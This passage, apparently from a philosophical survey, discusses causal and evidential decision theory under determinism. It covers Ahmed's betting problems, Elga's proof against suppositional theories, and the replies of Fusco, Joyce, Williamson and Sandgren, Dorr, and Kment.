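If Ruth has credence 0.6 that D is true and she will endorse it, endorsing is worth 0.6 and denying 0.61. If that credence is 0.2, they are worth 0.2 and 0.21. The table leaves out some unusual worlds where D is false only because of a miracle that produced her actual denial. Her denial is right in such a world, but if she had endorsed D, D might have been true, and then she would have been right too. These worlds can narrow the gap between the options but can't reverse it, because whenever endorsing would make her right, so would denying, as Williamson and Sandgren show.

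Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* that it would be strange for Ruth to defend denying D. If a colleague asked whether she believed D, she would have to say that she did, but that D would have been false if she had endorsed it.

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz also derives CDT's advice without considering what would have happened. Adapted to Ruth's case, his argument covers the two possibilities for H one at a time.

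- If H is true and she denies D, D must be false, so she is certainly right. If she endorses D, she is only very probably right.
- If H is false and she endorses D, D must again be false, so she is certainly wrong. If she denies D, she has at least a small chance of being right.

Denying D comes out better in both cases.

Not every formulation of CDT gives this advice. If we divide the possibilities into D and not D, and give each the same weight whichever option Ruth is considering, endorsing D is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 0.01. Williamson and Sandgren base their repair of CDT on this division.

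### What exactly is the bet about?

Ahmed first presents Betting on the Past using the proposition that the past was such as to *cause* the agent to take Bet 2, then replaces this with more precise wording. Schwarz thinks readers may form their opinion about one proposition and apply it to another.

| Proposition | Can Ruth make it false by raising her hand? | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The past causes her to keep her hand down | Yes | Bet 2 |
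| The past and the true laws, whatever they are, entail that she keeps it down | Yes, on the most natural reading | Bet 2 |
| The past and D entail that she keeps it down (G) | No | Bet 1 |

CDT and Ahmed's intuition therefore conflict only over a proposition like G. In his article, Ahmed stipulates that the phrase "the laws of nature at" the actual world refers to the same laws even when we ask what is true in other worlds. He compares the phrase with the name "Benjamin Franklin", which refers to Franklin even when we discuss worlds where someone else invented bifocals. With this stipulation, Ruth can't control the proposition, so CDT recommends Bet 1.

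Schwarz uses a parody to show how misleading such phrases can be. Suppose you can bet that everything is just as it actually is, winning $1 if that is true and losing $10 if it is false. Or you can bet against it, winning $10 if it is false and losing $1 if it is true. Betting against a truism seems absurd. But suppose you expect to bet on it, and ask what would happen if you bet against it. You would be making a different bet, so things would not be just as they actually are, and you would apparently win $10.

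The logical truth that CDT seems to tell you to bet against is a sentence that expresses two different propositions. One is true whichever world turns out to be actual, so you can't lose by betting on it. The other is true only in this exact world, so almost nobody should bet on it. We tend to think of the first when someone offers us the bet and of the second when we ask what would have happened. Schwarz thinks people can confuse two readings of "the laws of the actual world" in the same way.

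G avoids this ambiguity by naming a particular set of laws, but this limits the argument to people who are confident of those laws. Ahmed's wording also covers someone who believes that some deterministic laws hold but has no idea which.

How the bet is settled also matters. No one can inspect the state of the world in 1900, so Ahmed suggests that the bookmaker could watch the agent's hand and infer whether the proposition was true. Schwarz objects that the payout would then depend on her hand, not on the state of the world in 1900. Ruth would lose $1 by raising her hand and win $1 by keeping it down. Since she controls her hand, CDT would agree that she should keep it down.

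A real test of CDT needs payoffs that depend on the state of the world in 1900 itself. A judge could settle the bets from a complete record of that state, without observing Ruth. Or we could drop the bets and suppose, as Schwarz does, that she wants a certain proposition about the past to be true.

Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the problem on, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. This is weak evidence if they imagined a bet that someone could settle by watching. In the version that is really about the past, Schwarz tentatively prefers raising the hand, as in Newcomb's problem. He shares Ahmed's intuition only about Betting on the Laws, which he considers the real challenge to CDT.

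### Elga's proof

Betting on the Past and Betting on the Laws refute a version of CDT only if that version gives the advice Ahmed attributes to it, so a causal decision theorist can always hope for a better version. Elga tries to remove this hope for all of what he calls suppositional theories, which weight an option's outcomes by suppositional credences and include EDT and most versions of CDT.

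His proof uses two problems. One is Betting on the Laws, with any credence in D above 1/2. The other is Newcomb on the Past, in which Ruth assigns value M to H being true and value T to keeping her hand down, where both values are positive and M is much larger than T.

| Newcomb on the Past | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand (A) | M | 0 |
| Keep it down (not A) | M + T | T |

Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs if H is the proposition that the million dollars is in the opaque box and raising her hand is taking only that box. Keeping her hand down gives her an extra T whether or not H is true, and she can't influence H, so a causal decision theorist should tell her to keep it down. Elga proves that the following claims can't all be true:

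- *Bet*: Ruth can face Betting on the Laws, and if she does, she should endorse D.
- *Two-box*: Ruth can face Newcomb on the Past, and if she does, she should keep her hand down.
- *Suppositional*: some suppositional theory gives the right advice in all such cases.

Let P_A be Ruth's credences on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P_notA her credences on the supposition that she keeps it down. The letters a to f stand for whatever numbers the theory assigns.

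| | H & D | H & not D | not H & D | not H & not D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_A | a | b | 0 | c |
| P_notA | 0 | d | e | f |

The two zeros mark impossible combinations, since A and H are either both true or both false if D is true. Each row has to add up to 1, and no number can be negative.

In Betting on the Laws, raising her hand is worth 1 if D is true, so its expected value is a. Keeping it down is worth 1 if D is false, so its expected value is d + f. By *Bet*, raising her hand has to be worth more:

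d + f < a. (1)

In Newcomb on the Past, raising her hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T(d + e + f), which is Md + T. By *Two-box*, keeping it down has to be worth more:

M(a + b) < Md + T,

so a + b − d < T/M. This has to hold for all positive values of M and T, including those that make T/M as close to zero as we like. So a + b − d can't be positive, and

a ≤ d − b. (2)

Putting (1) and (2) together gives d + f < d − b, and hence

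f + b < 0.

But f and b are probabilities, so their sum can't be negative.

*Two-box* and *Bet* conflict. Supposing that Ruth raises her hand, D implies H, so H is at least as probable as D. *Two-box* requires that H be no more probable supposing she raises her hand than supposing she keeps it down. Supposing she keeps it down, H implies that D is false, so not D is at least as probable as H. Therefore D, supposing she raises her hand to endorse it, can't be more probable than not D, supposing she keeps her hand down to deny D. But *Bet* requires D to be more probable.

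In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco points out that *Bet* doesn't follow from Ruth's confidence in D alone. Suppositional theories use her credence in D on the supposition of each act, which may be very different from her unconditional credence. In Fusco's example, Ruth is confident of a theory that rules out raising a hand faster than light, but she would endorse the theory by raising her hand faster than light. On the supposition that she endorses the theory, she should expect it to be false. *Bet* is plausible because raising a hand in the ordinary way doesn't seem to count against D.

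### Holding both the past and the laws fixed

Elga's second result explains why a better version of CDT is hard to find. Causal decision theorists often advise an agent to compare her options while holding fixed her opinions about everything she can't influence. Ruth can't influence H or D, so her credence in each should stay the same whichever act she supposes. Elga proves that no way of supposing can keep both credences fixed if P(D) is above 1/2.

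If supposing an act leaves her credence in H unchanged, then a + b = P(H) = d. If it also leaves her credence in D unchanged, then a = P(D) = e. The bottom row adds up to 1, so

d + e + f = (a + b) + a + f = 1,

which gives a = (1 − b − f)/2. So a, which equals P(D), is at most 1/2.

Ruth's conditional credences already led to this result when she treated her choice as no evidence about 1900. Elga's proof extends it to every kind of supposition, including those that causal decision theorists designed to ignore evidence about the past. The further her credence in H is from 0.5, the less confident she can be in D. For example, if P(H) is 0.9 or 0.1, P(D) can be at most 0.1.

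### Which credences does each argument need?

The table lists what Ruth needs for each argument. It also includes Psycho Insurance (Ahmed's problem about pressing a button and betting on a predictor's forecast) and a bet on D and H together.

| Argument | What Ruth needs | Does it need her act credence? |
|---|---|---|
| Betting on the Past, CDT's choice of Bet 1 | The belief that she can't influence G | No |
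| Betting on the Past, EDT's choice of Bet 2 | Credences in G conditional on each act | Only if these are ratios, and then any value except 0 or 1 will do |
| Betting on the Laws, CDT's denial of D | Some doubt about D | No, it affects the values but not their order |
| Elga's proof | Credences in combinations of H and D, on the supposition of each act | No number for P(A) or P(H) |
| Elga's second result | P(D) above 1/2 | No |
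| A bet on D and H together | High credences in both | Yes, they imply a high credence in A |
| Psycho Insurance | A credence about the forecast | Yes, CDT's advice can change with it |

As in Newcomb's problem, Ruth's act credence doesn't affect which option CDT prefers in Ahmed's two betting problems. The expected values CDT assigns to the two options always differ by $9 in Betting on the Past and by 1 − P(D) in the simple version of Betting on the Laws.

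One of Ahmed's defences of Betting on the Past does mention a credence that comes close to an act credence. Someone might object that two of the four payoffs are impossible if D is true, since Ruth can't raise her hand if G is true or keep it down if G is false. Without those payoffs, Bet 1 is a sure loss of $1 and Bet 2 a sure gain of $1, so even CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed replies that CDT has to count the impossible payoffs. Before Ruth knows what she will do, she has some credence in G, and CDT uses this credence to weight the payoffs of both bets.

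If Ruth is certain of D, her credence g in G equals her credence that she will keep her hand down. But Ahmed's reply doesn't depend on the value of g. CDT gives weight g to the impossible $10 win from Bet 1 and weight 1 − g to the impossible $10 loss from Bet 2. These weights add up to 1, so they can't both be zero.

If conditional credences are ratios, EDT can't compare the bets once Ruth is certain which one she will take, because the other bet then has probability zero, though CDT would still recommend Bet 1. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises the problem of zero probabilities for deterministic worlds in general, because a sufficiently accurate description of such a world gives probability zero to every act the agent doesn't perform. Elga sets aside options with probability zero as a technical complication.

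His proof also assumes that Ruth has the same credences in both problems, although she wants different things in them. He acknowledges that in at least one problem she must therefore be ignorant or mistaken about what she wants. He suggests either accepting this or using possibilities that leave out her desires. Fusco's reply challenges the assumption of identical credences and does use act credences, because what Ruth wants can affect what she expects to do.

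The bet on D and H together comes from Schwarz. Ruth has strong evidence for both. She can endorse the claim that both are true by raising her hand, or deny it by keeping her hand down. Supposing she keeps it down, D and H can't both be true, so her denial would certainly be right. Supposing she raises it, D might still be false, so her endorsement might be wrong. Therefore, according to every suppositional theory, including EDT, she should deny a claim that she is nearly certain is true.

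This case requires an act credence. If Ruth is nearly certain of both D and H, she must also be nearly certain that she will raise her hand, even though she should keep it down according to both EDT and CDT. If she knows that she follows one of these theories, she should expect to keep it down, so she can't remain nearly certain of both D and H.

### Does it matter if the act credence is unavailable?

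Neither EDT's advice nor CDT's requires Ruth to compute what D and the past imply about her hand. By the definition of G, if she keeps her hand down and D is true, then G is true. So, given that she keeps her hand down, her credence in G must be at least as high as her credence in D. She can see this without knowing anything about individual particles in 1900. Being unable to do the computation even helps EDT, because it keeps the probability of each act above zero.

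Suppose instead that her act credence changes what she does, for example because she is contrary. This affects the probability of G, but not how strongly G depends on her act if D is true. Bet 1 still pays $9 more whether G is true or false, and EDT still recommends Bet 2 as long as both acts have nonzero probability and she remains confident enough of D.

The strong exclusion thesis is a bigger threat because it also rules out Ruth having a credence in G or H while she is confident of D. The argument for Bet 1 survives because it proceeds column by column and doesn't use a credence in G. EDT's verdict can also survive if conditional credences are basic, since Ruth can then have a credence in G conditional on keeping her hand down without having any credence that she will keep it down.

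Elga's proof is more vulnerable. A causal decision theorist would normally derive Ruth's credence in H on the supposition of each act from her credence in H itself. If she has none, some of the numbers a to f are missing, and the theorist can't calculate an average in Newcomb on the Past. CDT can still recommend keeping her hand down, because that option pays T more whether H is true or false. In Betting on the Laws, the theorist could divide the possibilities into D and not D and recommend endorsing D. CDT would then recommend what *Bet* and *Two-box* require, but the theorist would have to give up *Suppositional*.

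But Schwarz's argument for denying D also treats the cases where H is true and where H is false separately, without assigning a probability to either. It needs only credences in D conditional on H and an act, and these can also be basic. So a causal decision theorist who reasons case by case about H in Newcomb on the Past has to explain why Ruth shouldn't reason the same way in Betting on the Laws, and denying that she has a credence in H doesn't explain this.

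Saying that Ruth has an act credence that plays no role in her choice doesn't help either. CDT treats the act credence this way in Betting on the Past, where it makes no difference to the $9 gap.

### Can an embedded agent have any of these credences?

A more radical objection applies even to Ruth's credences in H conditional on her acts. In Elga's proof, propositions are sets of possible worlds, so Ruth has to give the same credence to any two descriptions of the same set. H has at least two such descriptions. One mentions D and her hand, and the other is the enormous list of qualifying states in 1900 that Schwarz would ideally use.

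Ruth may be 90% confident of H under the description, because she usually raises her hand. But if someone gave her the list without explaining it, she wouldn't know that it had anything to do with her hand. To work that out herself, she would have to run D forward from each state on the list, which is far beyond an embedded agent. So she seems to have different attitudes to different descriptions of the set of worlds, rather than a single credence in it.

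This would also change what EDT recommends. If the proposition in Betting on the Past is an unexplained list of all the states that make G true, then as far as Ruth can tell, her choice is no evidence about whether the actual state is on the list. EDT then agrees with CDT in recommending Bet 1, since it pays $9 more either way. The two theories disagree only if she knows how the list relates to her hand.

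But if a trustworthy person tells her that the list contains exactly the states that lead under D to her keeping her hand down, she can reason from that fact without calculating it herself. Similarly, someone who has never calculated the trillionth digit of pi can reasonably have credence 1/10 that it is a 7, even though the answer is already settled.

Fusco compares D to Dolly, a former roommate who predicts your choices very accurately. You can trust Dolly's prediction without knowing what it is or being able to reproduce her reasoning. Similarly, Ruth can be confident that D is true even though she doesn't know the initial conditions and so can't tell what D predicts about her hand. Her confidence in D still gives her a high credence that, whatever she does, D and the past together imply it.

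A rough credence is enough for this. On the assumptions that gave the figure of 0.82, EDT recommends Bet 2 whether P(D) is 0.85 or 0.95. Elga's proof compares probabilities without using their exact values.

Ruth's limits as a reasoner could still affect the two zeros in his table. She might give an impossible combination some credence if she hasn't noticed that it is impossible, and the proof fails if those cells can be positive. But she can see in one step from the definition of H that D and H can't both be true if she keeps her hand down, and in one more that D can't be true and H false if she raises it. If she understands H well enough to care whether it is true, she can take both steps without simulating anything.

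## How do causal decision theorists reply, and which replies turn on self-prediction?

Causal decision theorists have replied to Elga's proof by giving up one of the two verdicts, denying that CDT must provide Ruth with any advice in these cases, or rejecting the proof's assumptions about what follows when Ruth supposes an act. Most of these replies concern counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if Ruth had acted differently. Fusco's reply openly relies on Ruth's credences about her own act. Some of the others also depend on such credences, although their defenders present them as replies about something else.

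### Is Ruth making a decision at all?

Joyce replied to Ahmed in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. According to Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), Joyce's main claim is that in a deterministic case the agent couldn't have done otherwise, whatever she does, and so couldn't have done better. On this view, questions about what she should do have no answer.

This seems to imply that nobody ever faces a choice if determinism is true, because the past and the laws then exclude all but one of a person's options. Joyce replies that whether a person faces a choice depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can divide them into "rain" and "no rain", and both states leave both options open. Ruth can't use such a division in Betting on the Past, because her winnings depend on G. If she is certain of her laws (D),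 G settles what she does, so each state entails a single act. Joyce thinks that someone who deliberates about such states is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one".

Joyce objects that only one option is open to Ruth, but he doesn't deny that she can have a credence about which one it is. His objection therefore differs from the exclusion thesis, and he thinks nobody could make a deliberate decision without act credences.

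Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that if Ruth has some doubt about D, Joyce tells her to compare her options on the assumption that D is false, since only then does she have a real choice. On that assumption, Bet 1 still pays $9 more whether G is true or false, so she should take it. The same reasoning would lead her to deny D in Betting on the Laws, because if D is false, denying it is certainly right.

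Kment shows how expensive this policy can be. Suppose Ruth is nearly certain that determinism is true. If she bets on it, she wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If she ignores the outcomes under determinism, she will bet against it to win $1, even though she is nearly certain to lose $1,000,000. Kment also doubts that determinism takes away her choice, since the past might determine what she does by determining that she genuinely decides to do it.

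Sandgren and Williamson object that people in deterministic cases can clearly need different advice. One of their examples has three possible states and two options.

| | State P | State Q | State R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Second option | 100 | 0 | 0 |

State P determines that the agent takes the second option, while Q and R each determine that the agent takes the first. Barbara is practically certain of Q, and Ian is practically certain of R. Sandgren and Williamson think that Barbara should take the second option and Ian the first, and that it would be absurd to tell them both that there is nothing to decide. But the advice to Barbara is awkward, because her confidence in Q makes her practically certain that she will take the first option. If she expects to follow the advice, she can't stay that confident of Q.

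Another of their examples avoids this difficulty. It has three options and three equally likely states, each of which excludes a different option. The first option pays 100 in the state that excludes it and nothing in the others. The second and third options each pay nothing in the state that excludes them and 10 in the other two. Every state leaves a genuine choice, so Joyce can't dismiss the case. Under CDT, the first option has an expected value of 33.3 and the others 6.7 each, so CDT recommends the first option even though it pays nothing in any state where the agent can take it.

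### States that change with the act

A year later, the same two philosophers, Williamson and Sandgren, suggest a different reason why one of Ahmed's problems might not be a genuine decision: Ruth would have changed the state by acting differently. In the version of CDT that recommends denying D, a state is a list of what each act would bring about. If D is true and Ruth endorses it, Lewis's small miracles make the actual state "right either way". But in the world where she denies D, D is false, and it may be true there that she would have been wrong to endorse it.

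Williamson and Sandgren propose that a proper state must be one that would hold whatever the agent did. Their slogan is "you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference". By this rule, a bet on D isn't a genuine decision, and CDT gives no advice about it. They say we are convinced that Ruth should endorse D because we confuse this bet with a bet on whether the *actual* world obeys D, which they think CDT handles correctly.

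This argument is only about counterfactuals, and it would work just as well if Ruth had never wondered what she would do. It also doesn't help with Betting on the Past. Ruth can't make a difference to G, so the states there pass the test, and CDT still recommends Bet 1.

Schwarz has suggested that some of the credences in Elga's table may be undefined. If Ruth raised her hand, the past might still have been as it is, and so might the laws, but it doesn't follow that both would have been, since together they may rule out a raised hand. On the supposition that she raises it, Ruth could then have a credence in H and a credence in D, but none in the two combined. Elga's proof needs credences in the combinations, so it couldn't begin. Each of Ahmed's bets depends on only one of the two propositions, so she could still take Bet 1 and endorse D. Schwarz was uneasy about this approach because it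 isn't clear how to value the incomplete or inconsistent outcomes it uses. Here too, the missing credence is about a supposed situation, and Ruth's credence that she will in fact raise her hand could be well defined.

### Laws as predictors

Fusco accepts that Ruth faces genuine decisions in both of Elga's problems and that she has credences about what she will do. But Fusco argues that these credences change when Ruth learns what is at stake.

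She introduces the idea with a very reliable predictor who has left money in one of two towns in New Jersey. The predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that a certain man would stay there, and $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that he would take the free bus there. He has always stayed in Hoboken, so he starts out 75% confident that he will stay, and therefore that the money is there. CDT values staying at 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going at 0.25 × $15 = $3.75.

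If he adjusts his credences step by step towards whatever looks better, as in Skyrms's model of deliberation, he becomes certain that he will stay. Fusco prefers a more permissive version of CDT, which also allows him to get on the bus. On the way, he becomes more confident that he will reach Secaucus, and hence that the money is there. Once this credence passes 40%, going looks better than staying.

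To calculate how a change in act credences affects his other credences, Fusco uses a rule due to Richard Jeffrey. If P is the old credence function and P′ the new one, then for any proposition X

P′(X) = Σ P′(A) · P(X|A), summing over the available acts A.

Suppose the same man faces a different predictor. She has put $20 in his bank account if she predicted that he would stay in Hoboken, and he can collect another $5 in Secaucus whatever she predicted. This is a Newcomb problem, so according to CDT he should go to Secaucus, and as he goes he becomes less confident that he has the $20. So he can start both problems with the same credences, stay in Hoboken in one and go to Secaucus in the other, and end up with very different credences.

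Fusco thinks Elga's proof falls short here. It shows that no single set of credences can justify both endorsing D in Betting on the Laws and keeping the hand down in Newcomb on the Past, but not that someone who *starts* with a single set can't make both choices.

Fusco applies this to Ruth by treating the laws as the predictor, so that H is in effect the proposition that D predicts a raised hand. Suppose Ruth's credence in D is 0.99 whatever she does, and that she is initially undecided, with credence 0.5 that she will raise her hand. Her credence that D is true and predicts a raised hand is then 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.50. It rises to about 0.94 if the prize in Betting on the Laws makes her 95% confident that she will raise her hand, and falls to about 0.05 if the prizes in Newcomb on the Past make her 95% confident that she will keep it down.

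Someone might object that Ruth could face both problems at once, with a single set of credences. Fusco replies that this would be a new problem with combined payoffs, which needn't be a Newcomb problem. In Fusco's example, Ruth gets $1,000 for keeping her hand down. She also gets a prize if she raises her hand and D is true, or if she keeps it down and D is false. A third payment depends only on H. Ruth starts out confident that D predicts she will keep her hand down.

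If the prize is $2,000, raising her hand looks worth almost nothing at first, and keeping it down looks worth $1,000. But as Ruth becomes more confident that she will raise it, she also becomes more confident that D predicts this, and the value of raising it rises towards $2,000. If the prize is $100, raising her hand can never look better than keeping it down, so she keeps it down whatever she expects. Fusco concludes that Ruth can get the larger of the prize and the $1,000.

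### What does the shift in credence achieve?

Fusco treats keeping the hand down as a sure $1,000 in the figures for the $2,000 prize. This is questionable if D is true and predicts a raised hand. If Ruth kept her hand down anyway, either D would be false or the past would have been different. If the past were the same, D would be false and she would also get the $2,000 prize. The table shows what each act would pay if D is in fact true, excluding the payment that depends only on H.

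| | D predicts hand down: raise / keep down | D predicts hand up: raise / keep down |
|---|---|---|
| Fusco's figures | $0 / $1,000 | $2,000 / $1,000 |
| If the past would have been the same | $0 / $1,000 | $2,000 / $3,000 |
| If the laws would have been the same | $2,000 / $1,000 | $2,000 / $1,000 |

On Fusco's figures, the better act is the one that D predicts, so CDT's advice depends on Ruth's credence about what she will do. But Fusco holds the past fixed in the first column and the laws fixed in the second. If Ruth holds the past fixed in both columns, keeping her hand down is always $1,000 better, and if she holds the laws fixed in both, raising it is always better by the same amount. Either way, her act credence doesn't affect CDT's advice.

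The same difficulty arises in Betting on the Laws by itself. Fusco accepts that supposing an act shouldn't change Ruth's credence in anything the act can't influence. H is about the past, so her credence in it should be the same on both suppositions. In Elga's table, a + b then equals d. Endorsing D is worth a and denying it is worth d + f, so endorsing it can never be worth more. Moving Ruth's act credence from 0.5 to 0.95 changes these values but not their order.

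To get both verdicts Fusco wants, Ruth has to hold D fixed when she bets on the laws and H fixed in Newcomb on the Past. Fusco does say that a causal decision theorist who endorses D presumably thinks her act makes no difference to whether D is true. But then Ruth escapes Elga's proof because she supposes her acts differently in the two problems, and the shift in her act credence contributes nothing to her escape.

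Calum McNamara has defended a version of CDT that allows for the way counterfactuals depend on context, and a theory of that kind might permit such a switch. It would not need act credences, but it would need a rule for what Ruth should hold fixed when some prizes in a single choice depend on D and others on H, as in Fusco's combined problem.

### Fusco's reply and the exclusion thesis

If the strong exclusion thesis is true, Ruth has no act credence while she deliberates, so she has no starting point for Skyrms's process and nothing to put into Jeffrey's rule. Fusco's story about credences that drift towards one act or the other would then not apply.

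Her final recommendation assumes less than this story does, though. She recommends that an agent choose, if possible, an act whose value doesn't fall below that of any alternative as the act's probability approaches 1. The man in Hoboken can apply this test without predicting what he will do. Given that he stays, the money is almost certainly in Hoboken, so staying is better. Given that he goes, it is almost certainly in Secaucus, so going is better. Both acts therefore pass. The test uses credences conditional on each act, and if those are basic, as Hájek thinks, a defender of the strong thesis could accept it. The test is also compatible with the weak thesis, which forbids only credences of 0 and 1.

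Fusco also assumes that Ruth can raise her confidence in either act at will, and be justified in doing so. Fusco agrees with Joyce that someone who couldn't do this might not face a real decision. The assumption suits the self-fulfilling beliefs that Joyce and Velleman describe, but not a credence that Ruth bases on evidence. Ruth can't decide to have a different record of raising her hand, and if she had deduced her act credence from D and her evidence about the past, she couldn't adjust it at will. So although Fusco's reply treats laws as predictors, it doesn't use act credences that Ruth has deduced from the laws.

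### Would the past have been different?

The philosophers Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman reject Lewis's small miracles. On their view, if determinism is true and Ruth had acted differently, the laws would have been the same but the past would have differed all the way back.

A causal decision theorist who accepts these counterfactuals agrees with Ahmed about both of his problems. D would have been true whichever act Ruth chose, so she should endorse it if she thinks it is more likely true than false. G would have been true if she had kept her hand down and false if she had raised it, so she should take Bet 2 if she is certain of D. Neither comparison uses her credence about which act she will choose.

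It sounds odd to say that the early universe would have been different if Ruth had kept her hand down. According to Williamson and Sandgren, Dorr replies that the differences would be tiny, in facts such as the exact arrangement of atoms. People devote their lives to discovering the laws of nature, but hardly anybody tries to discover the exact arrangement of atoms in the distant past, so it is less strange to say that the arrangement would have been different than to say that the laws would have been.

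The larger difficulty is that Ahmed's problems return in a new form. Williamson and Sandgren imagine a scientist who is convinced of determinism and has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a particular state. She can endorse or deny this hypothesis in a paper, and she only wants to be right. Suppose the hypothesis is true and she endorses it. On Dorr's view, if she had denied it, the past would have been different and the hypothesis would have been false, so she would have been right either way. Denying it therefore never looks worse than endorsing it, just as denying D never looked worse on Lewis's account. Kment constructs a mirror image of Betting on the Past. He takes the actual state of the world yesterday as given and asks whether the laws lead from that state to the agent keeping her hand down. On Dorr's view, nothing she does would change the answer, so CDT recommends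 Bet 1 again.

This reply also gives up one of Elga's three claims. In Newcomb on the Past, if Ruth is certain of D, then H would have been true had she raised her hand and false had she kept it down. Raising it therefore gets her the large prize M and keeping it down gets her only T, so under CDT she should raise it, which is equivalent to taking one box.

### The same past and the same laws

Most people want to say that neither the past nor the laws would have been different if Ruth had acted differently. Gallow defends this position. The difficulty is that no possible world has the actual past, the actual deterministic laws and a different act.

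Williamson and Sandgren accept this and add impossible worlds, following the philosopher Daniel Nolan. If D is true and Ruth keeps her hand down, the closest world in which she raises it is an impossible one that has the same state in 1900 and obeys D. Some impossible worlds have to count as closer than others, or the theory becomes useless. Nolan points out that a world in which Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much more like ours than a world in which every proposition is true, though both are impossible. Williamson and Sandgren therefore require the closest worlds to contain as few impossibilities as they can. Otherwise Ruth might have to consider a world in which she both endorses D and doesn't endorse it.

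With impossible worlds, D is fixed whatever Ruth does, so CDT tells her to endorse it if she is confident of it.

This reply gets around Elga's proof by rejecting the two zeros in his table. Suppose P(D) is 0.9, P(H) is 0.5, and Ruth regards D and H as independent. Since neither depends on her act, the two rows of the table are now identical.

| | H & D | H & not D | not H & D | not H & not D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
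| Supposing she raises her hand | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

She endorses D because 0.9 is more than 0.1. In Newcomb on the Past, she keeps her hand down because doing so is worth T more. She gets both verdicts by giving a credence of 0.45 to something she knows is impossible, whichever act she supposes.

Their other suggestion uses rigid designators, expressions that pick out the same thing even when we talk about other possible worlds. Suppose Ruth is betting on whether the *actual* world obeys D. If she had denied D, D would have been false in the world where she did so, but it would still have been true that our world obeys D. So if she is confident of D, she does best to endorse it. This approach needs only possible worlds, but it has strange results. In the nearby world where Ruth's counterpart denies D, D is false, yet the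 counterpart loses the bet because the bet is about our world. Ruth must also give an intermediate credence to a proposition that is either necessarily true or necessarily false.

Neither suggestion helps with Betting on the Past. G is fixed on both, so CDT recommends Bet 1, and Williamson and Sandgren regard this as a mistake. Rigid designators even create a new problem. Let B be the proposition that Ruth *actually* takes a certain bet, which costs her $10 if B is true and pays $100 if B is false. If she turns it down, she gets nothing. Taking the bet obviously loses money. But if b is her credence in B, CDT values the bet at

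100(1 − b) − 10b = 100 − 110b dollars,

which is positive if b is below 10/11. And b is her credence that she will take the bet. So the device that was meant to anchor the laws leads to a case in which CDT's advice turns on self-prediction, and in which the agent who thinks she is unlikely to bet is the one who gets bad advice.

### Leaving out outcomes that the laws exclude

Sandgren and Williamson deal with cases like this by changing the calculation. In their leading example, Simone is certain of determinism and can bet on a proposition about the past that she considers 99% likely. If she bets, she wins a $10,000 car if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But she knows that the proposition and the laws together determine that she won't bet, so the laws rule out her winning the car.

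They accept that Simone would win the car if the proposition were true and she bet, but they don't think this gives her a reason to bet. Their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, has three steps.

1. For each act, find the states in which the laws rule that act out.
2. Set those states aside, and scale up the credences in the remaining states until they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the value of the act in the usual way with the new credences.

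If Simone bets, the only remaining state is one in which she loses, so the bet is worth −$10 and she should refuse it. If Ruth is certain of D, the same reasoning excludes the two impossible payoffs in Betting on the Past, so she should take Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, no combination of act and state is excluded, so the agent still takes both boxes.

In Betting on the Past, this method gives the same result as EDT, since setting aside the states that exclude an act has the same effect as conditioning on the act. Sandgren and Williamson insist that they disregard the excluded outcomes because it is futile to try to bring them about, and not, as in EDT, because the act is evidence against them. But like EDT, their method has trouble with certainty. If Ruth is already certain that she will take Bet 2, she has no credence left to scale up when she evaluates Bet 1. As long as she isn't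 certain which bet she will take, how likely she thinks she is to take either one doesn't affect the result.

What Ruth should do is less clear if she isn't certain of D. She might be 99% confident that G, if true, determines that she takes Bet 2, and 99% confident that G, if false, determines that she takes Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson offer three standards for disregarding an outcome and don't choose between them. If the standard is certainty, she disregards nothing, and the theory recommends Bet 1, as CDT does. If it is high confidence, she should take Bet 2, but a tiny change in her confidence near the threshold could reverse the advice. If it is knowledge, the advice depends on whether she knows that the outcome would violate the laws.

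The theory also doesn't tell her to endorse D in Betting on the Laws unless she adds impossible worlds or rigid designators. Even then, she should deny D if a physicist convinces her that D determines that she will deny it. In that case, endorsing D is worth nothing, and denying it is worth her credence that D is false, perhaps 0.01. Williamson and Sandgren think this advice is correct, although following it almost guarantees that she will say something false.

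Kment finds another gap in the theory. Suppose Ruth is certain of determinism, and someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 60% chance of landing tails. Raising her hand wins $1 if G is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if G is true and the coin landed tails. She can lawfully win or lose with either act, so Selective Causal Decision Theory excludes nothing and agrees with CDT. If g is her credence in G, raising her hand is worth 0.6g + 0.4 dollars and keeping it down is worth 0.6g dollars, so both theories recommend raising it. But if she raises her hand, G is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she keeps it down, G is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance.

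### Assuming that the option is possible

Kment's own theory gets this case right. On this theory, Ruth should accept every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. She doesn't know all of these facts, so she considers the different ways they might be. When she evaluates an option, she first assumes that it is *compatible* with those facts, whatever they are, and then works out how good the outcome would be.

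Let Det be the proposition that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A, and let ◇A be the proposition that they are compatible with A. Her evaluation of A is then

U(A) = P(Det|◇A) · EDT(A|Det) + P(not Det|◇A) · CDT(A|not Det),

where EDT(A|Det) is the value that EDT gives A on the assumption that Det is true, and CDT(A|not Det) is the value that CDT gives it on the assumption that Det is false. The more weight she gives to determinism, the more her evaluation resembles EDT's.

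If Ruth is certain of D, Kment's theory agrees with EDT and recommends Bet 2. It can still recommend Bet 2 if she isn't certain. Suppose P(D) is 0.99, both acts are open to her if D is false, and her credence in G is 0.5 whether or not D is true. On Kment's theory, Bet 1 is then worth about −$0.89 and Bet 2 about $0.89.

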